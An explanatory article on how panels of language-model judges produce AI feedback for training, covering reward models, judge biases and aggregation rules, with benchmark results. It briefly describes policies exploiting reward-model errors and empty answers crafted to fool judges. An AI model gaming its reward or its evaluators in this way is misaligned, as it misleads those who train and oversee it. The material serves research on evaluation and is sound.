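# Panels of language-model judges as a source of AI feedback

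## How language models act as judges and how their verdicts become training data

In AI feedback, language models instead of people judge which of a model's outputs are better, and the model is then trained on those verdicts. A language model in this role is called a judge. Several judges form a panel when their verdicts on the same item are combined; some papers use the terms "jury" or "ensemble" instead. AI feedback grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid workers supply the verdicts, and it otherwise works in mostly the same way.

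Verdicts help teach a model what the earlier stages of training leave out. Pretraining teaches it to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers teaches it to follow instructions. But for qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity, there is rarely one correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

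### From one verdict to a changed model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, at the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring. Another model's summary adds that it is his first date, that the two will cycle there and that he is nervous.

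Suppose a judge has to choose between two summaries of a post. A program puts the post and both summaries into the judge's prompt, with an instruction to pick the summary that better conveys the post. If the judge answers "B", the program stores the post with summary B marked as chosen and the other as rejected. This record is a preference label, and a training set holds tens of thousands of them.

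The next step turns the labels into a reward model, which can give any output a score. Developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single number r, and adjust the whole until chosen outputs score above rejected ones. For each label the training procedure minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen summary scores two points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Once trained, the reward model can score summaries that no judge has evaluated, so a limited number of labels can provide feedback for a long training run.

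The policy, the model that the feedback is meant to improve, then writes an output. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (in early systems, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model only approximates the verdicts behind it, and a policy that moves far from its starting point can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, τ·log(π(output)/π_ref(output)), where π is the probability under the policy, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

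Direct preference optimization (DPO) shortens this process by dropping the reward model. Under the penalised objective, the reward of an output equals τ times the log-ratio of the best policy's probability to the frozen copy's, plus a term that cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore replace r in the loss above with this scaled log-ratio and train the policy directly on the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also skipped the reward model, by asking a judge for a score during reinforcement learning, and got better results than with a reward model trained on AI labels.

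Many recent systems that use a judge's scores directly as rewards train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's reward is measured relative to the rest of its group. In one setup from *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the policy writes four outputs and a judge scores each from 1 to 10. If the scores are 4, 6, 6 and 8, subtracting the mean of 6 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.41, as many implementations do, gives −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last output more likely and the first less likely.

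*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found a tendency toward leniency among thirteen judge models. Under GRPO, leniency does no damage if a judge gives every output in a group two extra points, because subtracting the group's average score removes the excess. Giving two extra points only to the longest output does cause damage, because it raises that output's score relative to the others.

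Judges' scores can also be useful without updating the model. In best-of-K selection, developers sample K outputs from the model and keep the one that the judge or panel scores highest. They do this to serve better answers or to pick examples for later training.

### Why developers turned to judges

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human labels to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But collecting the labels was slow and needed close management. Ouyang and colleagues screened and hired about 40 contractors and used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. To collect 64,832 comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a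 shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 language-model judges in five weeks of March and April 2026, more than eight times Stiennon and colleagues' total. List prices for those judges ranged from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). At those prices, reading a thousand-token comparison costs at most half a cent, plus a little for the short verdict.

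Lee and colleagues found that models trained on AI labels performed comparably to models trained on human labels in summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI feedback improved on a supervised baseline even when the judge was the same checkpoint as the initial policy, which suggests that a model can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can write one. The method's name, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), comes from Constitutional AI, a 2022 Anthropic method that pools a judge's verdicts over written principles. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually.

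### Three forms of verdict

A judge can give its verdict as a pairwise choice, a numerical score or a rubric score. The summary example used a pairwise choice. Some protocols also let the judge answer "equal" or say how strong its preference is. A numerical score rates one output by itself, which suits reinforcement learning because the number can serve as the reward. For a rubric score, the judge scores the output on each item in a written list of weighted criteria, and the weighted total is the reward.

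Rubrics have become a common source of training reward. *Rubricon* (2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 health prompts, with rewards from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which checked the answers against automatically written criteria. At every checkpoint, the trained model did better on held-out prompts than one trained with the strongest competing rubrics. The same Gemini model graded the held-out answers against criteria from human experts, so part of the gain could be adaptation to that one judge.

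A judge can favor different answers depending on whether it scores them or compares them. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows judges that score one answer higher and then choose the other in a direct comparison. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 clinicians' questions and then judge all eight answers with the names hidden. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did. But in the same session it ranked those answers above 93.7% of the competing answers, and 2.22 places higher than the other judges did.

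### A model of noisy choice

Reward learning needs some assumption about how a verdict relates to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the literature on learning from people also calls Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

U is the hidden utility, or quality, of each option. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the annotator, the person who labels the comparison, picks the better one. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an apple worth 8 and a banana worth 2. An annotator with β = 0.5 picks the apple with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 95%. With β = 0.1 that drops to 65%, and with β = 0 the annotator picks at random. The annotator with β = 0.5 is less reliable when the options are closer in utility, and picks the apple over a pear worth 7 only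 62% of the time.

The reward-model loss given earlier is this formula with β set to 1 for everyone, fitted by maximum likelihood. The formula depends only on differences in utility, so the absolute level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

The formula describes noise, which averages out as labels accumulate. It does not describe a judge's bias toward long answers. A judge with this bias may choose very consistently, but its choices follow a different utility, quality plus a bonus for length, and more labels from it only make the reward model learn that bonus more precisely.

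### Biases of single judges

Position bias is a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first slot's win rate departs from 50% and found gaps from 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B). The effect grows when the candidates are close. When Zarei, Chang and colleagues swapped the order of equal-length summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. A judge's position bias on one task also poorly predicts its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a modest bias of 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but on the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of 908 order-dependent cases and the first slot in both orders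 in one.

Studies disagree on how much judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges) on a benchmark of general conversation. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, but only 57% once they held summaries to a fixed length. In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, doubling the length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Longer medical answers may be more complete, so this result doesn't separate bias from quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026), unrelated to the 2024 paper of that name, separates the two by testing padded answers. Three of its five judges favoured the padding, while a Claude model slightly disfavoured it. Length bias has probably shrunk in some settings but hasn't disappeared.

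Judges also tend to favour their own text and text by related models. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly, so recognising the names cannot be the main cause. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open-weight model families. No judge saw its own output, but text from the judge's family still had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this advantage was associated with how predictable the judge found the text. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries, so the bias is not universal.

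If a preference dataset mixes outputs from several models, a judge's tendency to give its own model family higher scores will carry over into the reward model. In a GRPO group, all outputs come from the same policy, so a uniform bonus cancels out, though a judge that scores predictable text higher could still favour some outputs over others.

### People disagree too

Human labels are an imperfect standard for evaluating judges because people often disagree. Freedman and colleagues put the disagreement among annotators and researchers in early preference-training work at 23% to 37%. The low end matches Stiennon and colleagues' project, where labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The high end matches *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reports about 63% agreement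 between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairwise choices, so agreement is lower still on a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa.

Agreement rates can be used to roughly estimate how reliable a single label is. If two annotators each independently pick the better option with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% then corresponds to p of about 0.87, and 63% to about 0.75, so a single human label in those projects was wrong perhaps one time in eight to one time in four. This is only a guide, because real annotators differ in skill and sometimes in values.

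Averaging several people's ratings helps because much of each person's error is individual. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 assistant responses. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the typical worker scored 0.320 against the average of the other workers, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 against the workers' average.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". Language-model judges often have low noise and high bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of any judge, but it agreed with itself almost perfectly (0.992) when asked the same questions again, so repeating the questions would not have revealed the bias.

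Developers who want to train on judges' verdicts therefore need to know whether a panel of different judges cancels out enough of these biases to beat a single good judge, and whether a model trained on such feedback stays close to what people prefer. Because human labels remain expensive, developers also need to decide which comparisons people should label and which people to ask.

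## Ways of combining the verdicts of several judges

Anyone who builds a panel has to choose the source of the separate verdicts and a rule for combining them into one verdict or score. These rules differ mainly in their assumptions about why judges disagree.

### Where the verdicts come from

Most panels combine models from different developers, in the hope that models with different training make different mistakes. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) built one panel from Mistral's Ministral-14B, Google's Gemma-12B and an Nvidia Nemotron model. The panel in *Language Model Council* (2024) had twenty models that judged one another's answers.

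A developer can also get several verdicts from one model by changing the prompt. Constitutional AI does this by prompting the same judge with different written principles. Another way is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, which cancels much of its position bias. But a bias toward long answers will probably remain however the prompt is worded, because all the verdicts come from the same model.

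The simplest panel samples one judge's answer to the same prompt several times. This averages out only the randomness of sampling, which is often small. With a judge as consistent as Qwen 3 8B, four more samples would add little to the first.

### Majority vote

A majority vote takes one choice from each judge, such as "A" or "B", and returns the choice with the most votes. The classic argument for it is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n judges (n odd) vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

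P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, either all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which gives 78.4%. Five such judges reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. If p is above one half, accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Below one half the theorem runs in reverse: with judges who are right 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time and a panel of five 31.7%.

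The gain from majority voting depends mostly on the judges' errors being independent, meaning that, given the right answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be mistaken. Suppose instead that every judge is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the worse answer is longer and better formatted. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is right only 73.6% of the time. No panel of any size exceeds 75%, because larger panels get the misleading quarter wrong more reliably.

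Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the independence and competence of voters are in fundamental tension, and the example shows how this can arise. The theorem requires judges who both err independently and do better than a coin flip. Within the misleading quarter of items, the judges err independently but do worse than a coin flip. Across all items, they do better than a coin flip, but their errors are correlated.

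Pairwise majority votes can also form a cycle when there are more than two candidates. If one judge ranks three outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Best-of-K selection then has no clear winner to keep, even though each judge is consistent.

### Vetoes and unanimity

A panel can set its threshold for accepting an output above or below half the votes. When judges check whether an output is acceptable, they often err in one direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Because these judges are right well under half the time on invalid outputs, a majority vote makes accuracy on those outputs worse.

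Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto instead, under which a few objections are enough to reject an output. If fourteen independent judges each flag 25% of invalid outputs and 4% of valid ones, requiring a majority of eight to reject an output catches about 1% of the invalid ones, while requiring four votes catches 48% and wrongly rejects only about 0.2% of the valid ones. Real judges are not independent, but the measured gain was also large. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary from a centre at the National University of Singapore, majority voting reduced the worst-case error from 17.6% to 14.8%, while a veto by four of fourteen judges reduced it to 2.8%. The veto was also less affected by missing data, which mattered because about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or absent. A regression that corrected for the judges' bias reduced the error to 1.2%,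 but it needed about 200 person-hours of human annotation.

A threshold of four votes to reject suits judges that are too agreeable. A panel of harsh judges would need a higher threshold, and a developer can't tell which kind they have without checking some outputs against the truth.

The strictest rule is unanimity, where the panel accepts an output only if every judge does. This makes sense when a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested it on SQL, the standard language for database queries. They had fifteen open models write queries for 82 requests and chose the six most accurate models as judges. Every possible panel of one to six judges then voted on the six models' 492 queries. Ullah and Serwadda checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten databases and comparing the results with those of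 a human-written query.

Single judges were poor at telling correct queries from wrong ones. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best single judge's acceptance rate was just under 40 percentage points higher for correct queries than for wrong ones. The best panels of two or three judges did slightly better. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

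If the judges had erred independently, the improvement should have been much larger. Three independent judges who each accept 98% of correct queries and 60% of wrong ones would all accept 94% of the correct queries and 22% of the wrong ones, a gap of more than 0.7. The small gain in the experiment suggests that several models tended to accept the same wrong queries. The choice of models also mattered a lot, and including the model that wrote the query did not reliably help, since codellama:34b could hardly tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones. Ullah and Serwadda tested no other voting rule, so their results don't show whether a rule such as requiring two judges to reject a query would have kept more of the good ones.

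### Mean scores and robust alternatives

When judges give numerical scores, the obvious rule is to average them. PoLL (Panel of LLM Evaluators), a 2024 design that many later panels follow, does this. If N judges make independent errors with mean zero and variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/N, so using nine judges cuts the typical error to a third of a single judge's.

Taking the mean also gives more influence to judges that use more of the scale. If one judge's scores range from 2 to 10 and another's only from 7 to 8, the average mostly follows the first judge's ranking. Standardising each judge's scores before averaging removes this effect.

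Acharya and colleagues are concerned with a different problem, that of judges who sometimes fail completely. A judge may return malformed output, which many programs record as a score of zero. It may also rate everything near the maximum, confuse one attribute with another, or return a number that isn't on the scale at all. If judge i fails with probability α_i, and its failed scores average μ_i when the true score is y, the expected value of the panel's mean is

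y + (1/N) · Σ α_i (μ_i − y).

This formula doesn't limit how far μ_i can be from y, so a single failing judge can shift the mean by any amount. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because a failed score that is N times further from y cancels the division by N.

The table shows the effect using scores from five judges on a ten-point scale. At first, all five judges work correctly. The last judge then returns either a zero after a formatting error or a 70 because it scored out of 100. In the final row, two judges score out of 100. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

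| Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 6, 8, 7, 7, 0 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 6, 8, 7, 7, 70 | 19.6 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 6, 8, 7, 70, 70 | 32.2 | 28.3 | 8 |

The median of five scores withstands two bad scores but not three. If most of the judges may be corrupt, no rule can recover the truth from the scores alone. The trimmed mean works only if the developer trims at least as many scores as are bad, and trimming too many discards good ones.

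RoPoLL, a method from Acharya and colleagues, replaces the mean with the geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to judges who score several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each verdict is treated as a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the verdicts. A program finds it by starting at the mean, weighting each verdict by one divided by its distance from the current point, moving to the weighted average, and repeating until the point stops moving. Taking the median of each attribute separately can miss a verdict whose individual scores look plausible but whose combination is strange.

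To test RoPoLL, Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges on three benchmarks and replaced up to half of the scores with bad ones. The most striking result came from off-scale scores. With 40% of scores corrupted, the mean of three judges had a typical error of about 4,951 on a benchmark with a scale of 0 to 4, compared with about 9.2 for RoPoLL. An error of 9.2 is still too large to be useful on that scale. At this corruption rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupt on 35% of items, and no median is reliable when most of its inputs are corrupt. Rejecting off-scale scores would also have prevented most of the error. With such a check on a ten-point scale, one bad judge in five can shift the mean by at most two points.

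The results for corruption that stays on the scale are more informative. When each attribute in 30% of the scores was set at random to the minimum or maximum, RoPoLL's error was 1.18 and the mean's was about 1.45 with the same three judges. When the bad scores were all zeros, the two rules' errors stayed within about 0.3 of each other in the panel that Acharya and colleagues examined. They also observed zeros without any tampering, at average rates of 0.6% on one benchmark, 3.4% on another and 0% on the last, though the smallest judge failed on 33% of one set of multilingual items. With no added corruption, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and usually less than 1% higher. So the geometric median protects against some corruption and adds little error otherwise, but most panels with a decent output check will probably gain little from it.

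Software for running panels offers simpler options. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that can combine judges' scores using mean, median, trimmed-mean or weighted rules. The tool also reports the spread of the scores, which shows which items the judges disagree on. Some training methods use the spread of scores to discount or skip such items.

None of these rules removes a bias that most of the panel shares. If four of five judges add a point for length, the median includes that point.

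### Estimating reliability without human labels

Equal votes waste information when some judges are better than others. Patterns of agreement across many items can be enough to identify the better judges without human labels. Dawid and Skene published the standard method for doing this in 1979, to estimate the error rates of human observers.

The input is a table of verdicts, with a row for each item and a column for each judge. For every judge, the method estimates a confusion matrix, which lists how often the judge gives each verdict for each true label. It proceeds as follows:

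1. Give each item a provisional label from the votes. If two of three judges call an answer good, it starts as good with probability 2/3.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth, and count how often each judge says "good" for good items and for bad items. Estimate the overall share of good items as well.
3. Recompute each item's label with Bayes' rule: multiply the overall share of each label by the probability, under that label, of every verdict that the judges gave.
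4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose that half of all items are good. Judges A and B are lenient and label 90% of good items and 60% of bad ones "good". Judge C labels 80% of good items and 10% of bad ones "good". A and B label an item good, and C labels it bad. The weight for "good" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.081, and the weight for "bad" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162. The item is bad with probability 2/3, although the majority labelled it good.

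The method produces a probability for each item's label and an error profile for each judge. Multiplying the verdicts' probabilities in step 3 is valid only if judges err independently given the true label. When several judges share a bias, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy, and a judge without the bias appears unreliable. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared aggregation rules on six datasets of classifications or preferences, using panels of 11 to 20 small language-model judges. Dawid-Skene beat majority vote on three datasets, by as much as 10.5 percentage points, and lost on the other three, by 15 points on two of them.

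*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates judges' reliability from pairwise comparisons. Its model, BT-σ, extends the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each judge its own rationality parameter β (1/σ in the paper's notation). The input is each judge's probability of preferring one output to another, averaged over both orders to reduce position bias. If a judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the model uses 0.65. An optimiser then finds the output qualities and β values that best fit all the comparisons. The result is a single ranking of the outputs, which cannot contain a cycle, and a reliability estimate for every judge.

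This method can estimate judges' reliability without human labels because unreliable judges contradict themselves. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A doesn't fit any ranking, so it gets a low reliability estimate (β). Across eight judges of summaries, β had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and 0.72 with each judge's agreement with people.

The gain from weighting was small, however. On a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries, BT-σ reached a rank correlation of 0.505 with human scores, compared with 0.494 for the same model when it treated all judges as equally reliable and 0.452 for averaging the judges' probabilities. Fitting a ranking, even without weights, accounted for most of the improvement over averaging. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, but a developer without human labels would not have known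 to pick it.

BT-σ also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its answer words, which limited Qian and colleagues to open-weight judges. A judge that always chooses the longer answer is still consistent, because its choices never form a cycle. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the panel is consistent and shares such a preference, the final ranking may reflect it.

### Modelling what judges share

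Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, addresses shared bias directly. It assumes that judges' scores depend on an output's hidden quality and on hidden confounders, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once.

For numerical scores, CARE inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores across many items. An entry near zero in the inverted matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. Direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model, should produce a few large entries. Hidden factors that affect many judges leave a simple pattern across the whole matrix. CARE separates this pattern from the direct links and extracts the hidden factors from it. It treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each judge by how strongly its scores reflect that factor.

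A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles binary verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups that should be roughly independent given the hidden factors. It then uses how often the groups' verdicts occur together to infer the typical verdicts for good and bad outputs, with and without the confounder. Finally, it applies Bayes' rule to turn a new set of verdicts into a probability that the output is good.

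CARE had the lowest error on each of six datasets with numerical scores. On one of them, UltraFeedback, its error was 26.8% lower than that of majority vote, but only 9% lower than that of a plain average. CARE-Tensor beat both majority vote and averaging on all six datasets of classifications and preferences, while the version for numerical scores did worse than majority vote on three of those six. Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges empty answers designed to fool them. When the answer was just the phrase "Thought process:", majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. When it was just the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor accepted it 37% of the time, compared with 56% for majority vote.

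CARE assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores have in common. If length affects all the judges' scores more than quality does, CARE will weight the judges by how much they reward length, and no one can detect this mistake from the scores alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to check which factor is quality, which seems worthwhile whenever the verdicts will be used to train a model. In other tests, better aggregation has recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, so the gains are likely to be modest even with this check.

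### Choosing judges for each item

The methods so far give a judge one reliability for the whole dataset, but a judge may be good on short answers and bad on long ones. Jury-on-Demand, the system in *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), learns such differences from human scores. It trains a separate predictor for each judge, task and criterion on the judge's past scores, which are labelled good if they came close enough to a human expert's. The predictor then uses features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic, to estimate the probability that the judge's score on a new item will be good.

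For each item, the system selects the K judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those reliabilities. If three selected judges have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 3, 2 and 2, the result is (2.7 + 1.2 + 1.0) / 2.0 = 2.45, slightly above the plain average of 2.33.

Li and colleagues tested Jury-on-Demand with a pool of ten judges. On one task, rating whether answers were grounded in the documents that a model had retrieved, its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Averaging all ten judges gave 0.58, the best single judge 0.63, and a fixed set of weights fitted to human scores 0.65. The fixed weights therefore achieved about two thirds of Jury-on-Demand's gain over plain averaging, without choosing judges for each item.

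The system's selections made sense. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave full marks to long answers that were not grounded in the documents, and the system rarely selected it for long answers. But all the judges were less reliable on long and complex answers, and choosing among them could not make up for that. The predictors also transferred only partly to new subject areas, which is a concern in training because the policy's outputs may drift away from the texts the predictors learned from.

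### Debate instead of separate votes

Judges can also discuss an item before they decide. In ChatEval, a 2024 system, several judges with assigned roles debate the quality of an answer. Ullah and Serwadda report that this produced closer agreement with people than a single judge did. Discussion can help when one judge notices a factual error that the others missed. But the final verdicts are no longer independent, and a confident judge that is wrong may persuade the rest, so five matching votes after a debate are weaker evidence than five cast separately. Acharya and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether a single failing judge can distort a debate as badly as it can distort a mean. Debate also takes more computation, because each judge has to read the others' arguments as well as the answer. A developer who wants both independent verdicts and discussion could record the judges' separate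 verdicts first and start a debate only when they disagree.

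## Tests of judge panels against single judges

Whether a panel beats a single judge depends on which judge it is compared with. A developer who picks one of the panel's models at random can expect the models' average accuracy. One who knows which member is best at the task can use that model alone, and one with more money can use a stronger model from outside the panel. In published tests, panels usually beat their average member clearly and roughly match their best member. Results against stronger, more expensive judges are mixed.

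### Three small models against GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) first made the case for replacing one large judge with several small ones in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared GPT-4 on six datasets with PoLL, a panel made up of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The panel cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

Three of the datasets contained factual questions. The judges saw a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Human annotators also decided whether each answer was correct. The table shows each judge's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

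| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Average of the three members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 by 0.136 on Natural Questions, 0.065 on TriviaQA and 0.037 on HotpotQA. It also beat its members' average score on each dataset, by 0.02 to 0.03. It beat its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA it scored 0.006 below its best member, Haiku.

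GPT-4 was a surprisingly weak judge. On Natural Questions, its kappa was 0.627, lower than the 0.651 of a simple program that checked whether the reference answer appeared word for word in the model's answer. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own background knowledge instead of just matching the answer to the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725, which closed almost three quarters of the gap to the panel. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a prompt that helps one judge can hurt another. The result is good evidence that small models can match answers to references, but weaker evidence for tasks such as checking a mathematical argument, which Verga and colleagues left to later work.

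The panel also did best at ranking models on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with the ranking from people's votes, compared with 0.730 for GPT-3.5, the panel's best member, and 0.667 for GPT-4. If the ranking covered the nine models that the paper describes, swapping two adjacent models would change tau by 0.056, more than the panel's lead over GPT-3.5.

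A clearer benefit was fairness between the tested models. On multi-step HotpotQA questions, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy that each judge gave a model with the accuracy that people gave it. The difference varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5 as the judge and 2.2 for the panel. On another set of multi-step questions, individual judges overrated their own answers the most, but in a panel such a judge has only one vote in three.

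### Later panels and their best members

Several later studies compared a panel with each of its members. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) had three small open models rate how relevant passages were to search queries, on a four-level scale. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Eight frontier models compared two placements on six criteria, such as naturalness and helpfulness, and chose the first, the second or a tie. Some of the advertisements carried a "sponsored" label.

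In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on chatbots' replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. With clinicians' help, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people applied these criteria to 64 replies and settled their disagreements by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen model and Kimi K2 then judged the same replies.

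| Test | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search relevance (kappa) | 0.172 | 0.245 | 0.250 to 0.262 |
| Labelled advertisements (accuracy) | 46.42% | 48.14% | 47.87% |
| Unlabelled advertisements (accuracy) | 48.68% | 50.32% | 50.43% |
| Replies to psychosis (kappa) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The differences between the panels and their best members are all too small to rely on. The single judges' accuracies in the advertising test have margins of error of about 1.6 points, and the psychosis test used only 448 verdicts. The range in the first row covers five aggregation rules. Majority voting with ties broken at random scored highest, which suggests that the differences between the rules are mostly noise. The better of two GPT-4o judges on the same search task scored 0.252, about the same as the panel of small models.

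Rahmani and colleagues also built a panel from one model, Llama-3-8B, with three different prompts. The best prompt alone had a kappa of 0.237. Five rules for combining the prompts' judgments gave kappas between 0.202 and 0.244, and two of the rules did worse than the best prompt.

Other tests with newer judges give similar results. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models check answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, then formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the best five. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that a panel of nine was not meaningfully better than its best member.

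More judges do not reliably help either. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle risk, compared a panel of five judges with every possible panel of three drawn from it. The panel of five was right on 76.5% of the items where it reached a verdict, and the best trio on 78.4%. Sampling error could explain that difference, particularly since the best trio was selected as the highest scorer of ten. *AURA-Eval* adopted a different trio, which scored 74.7%.

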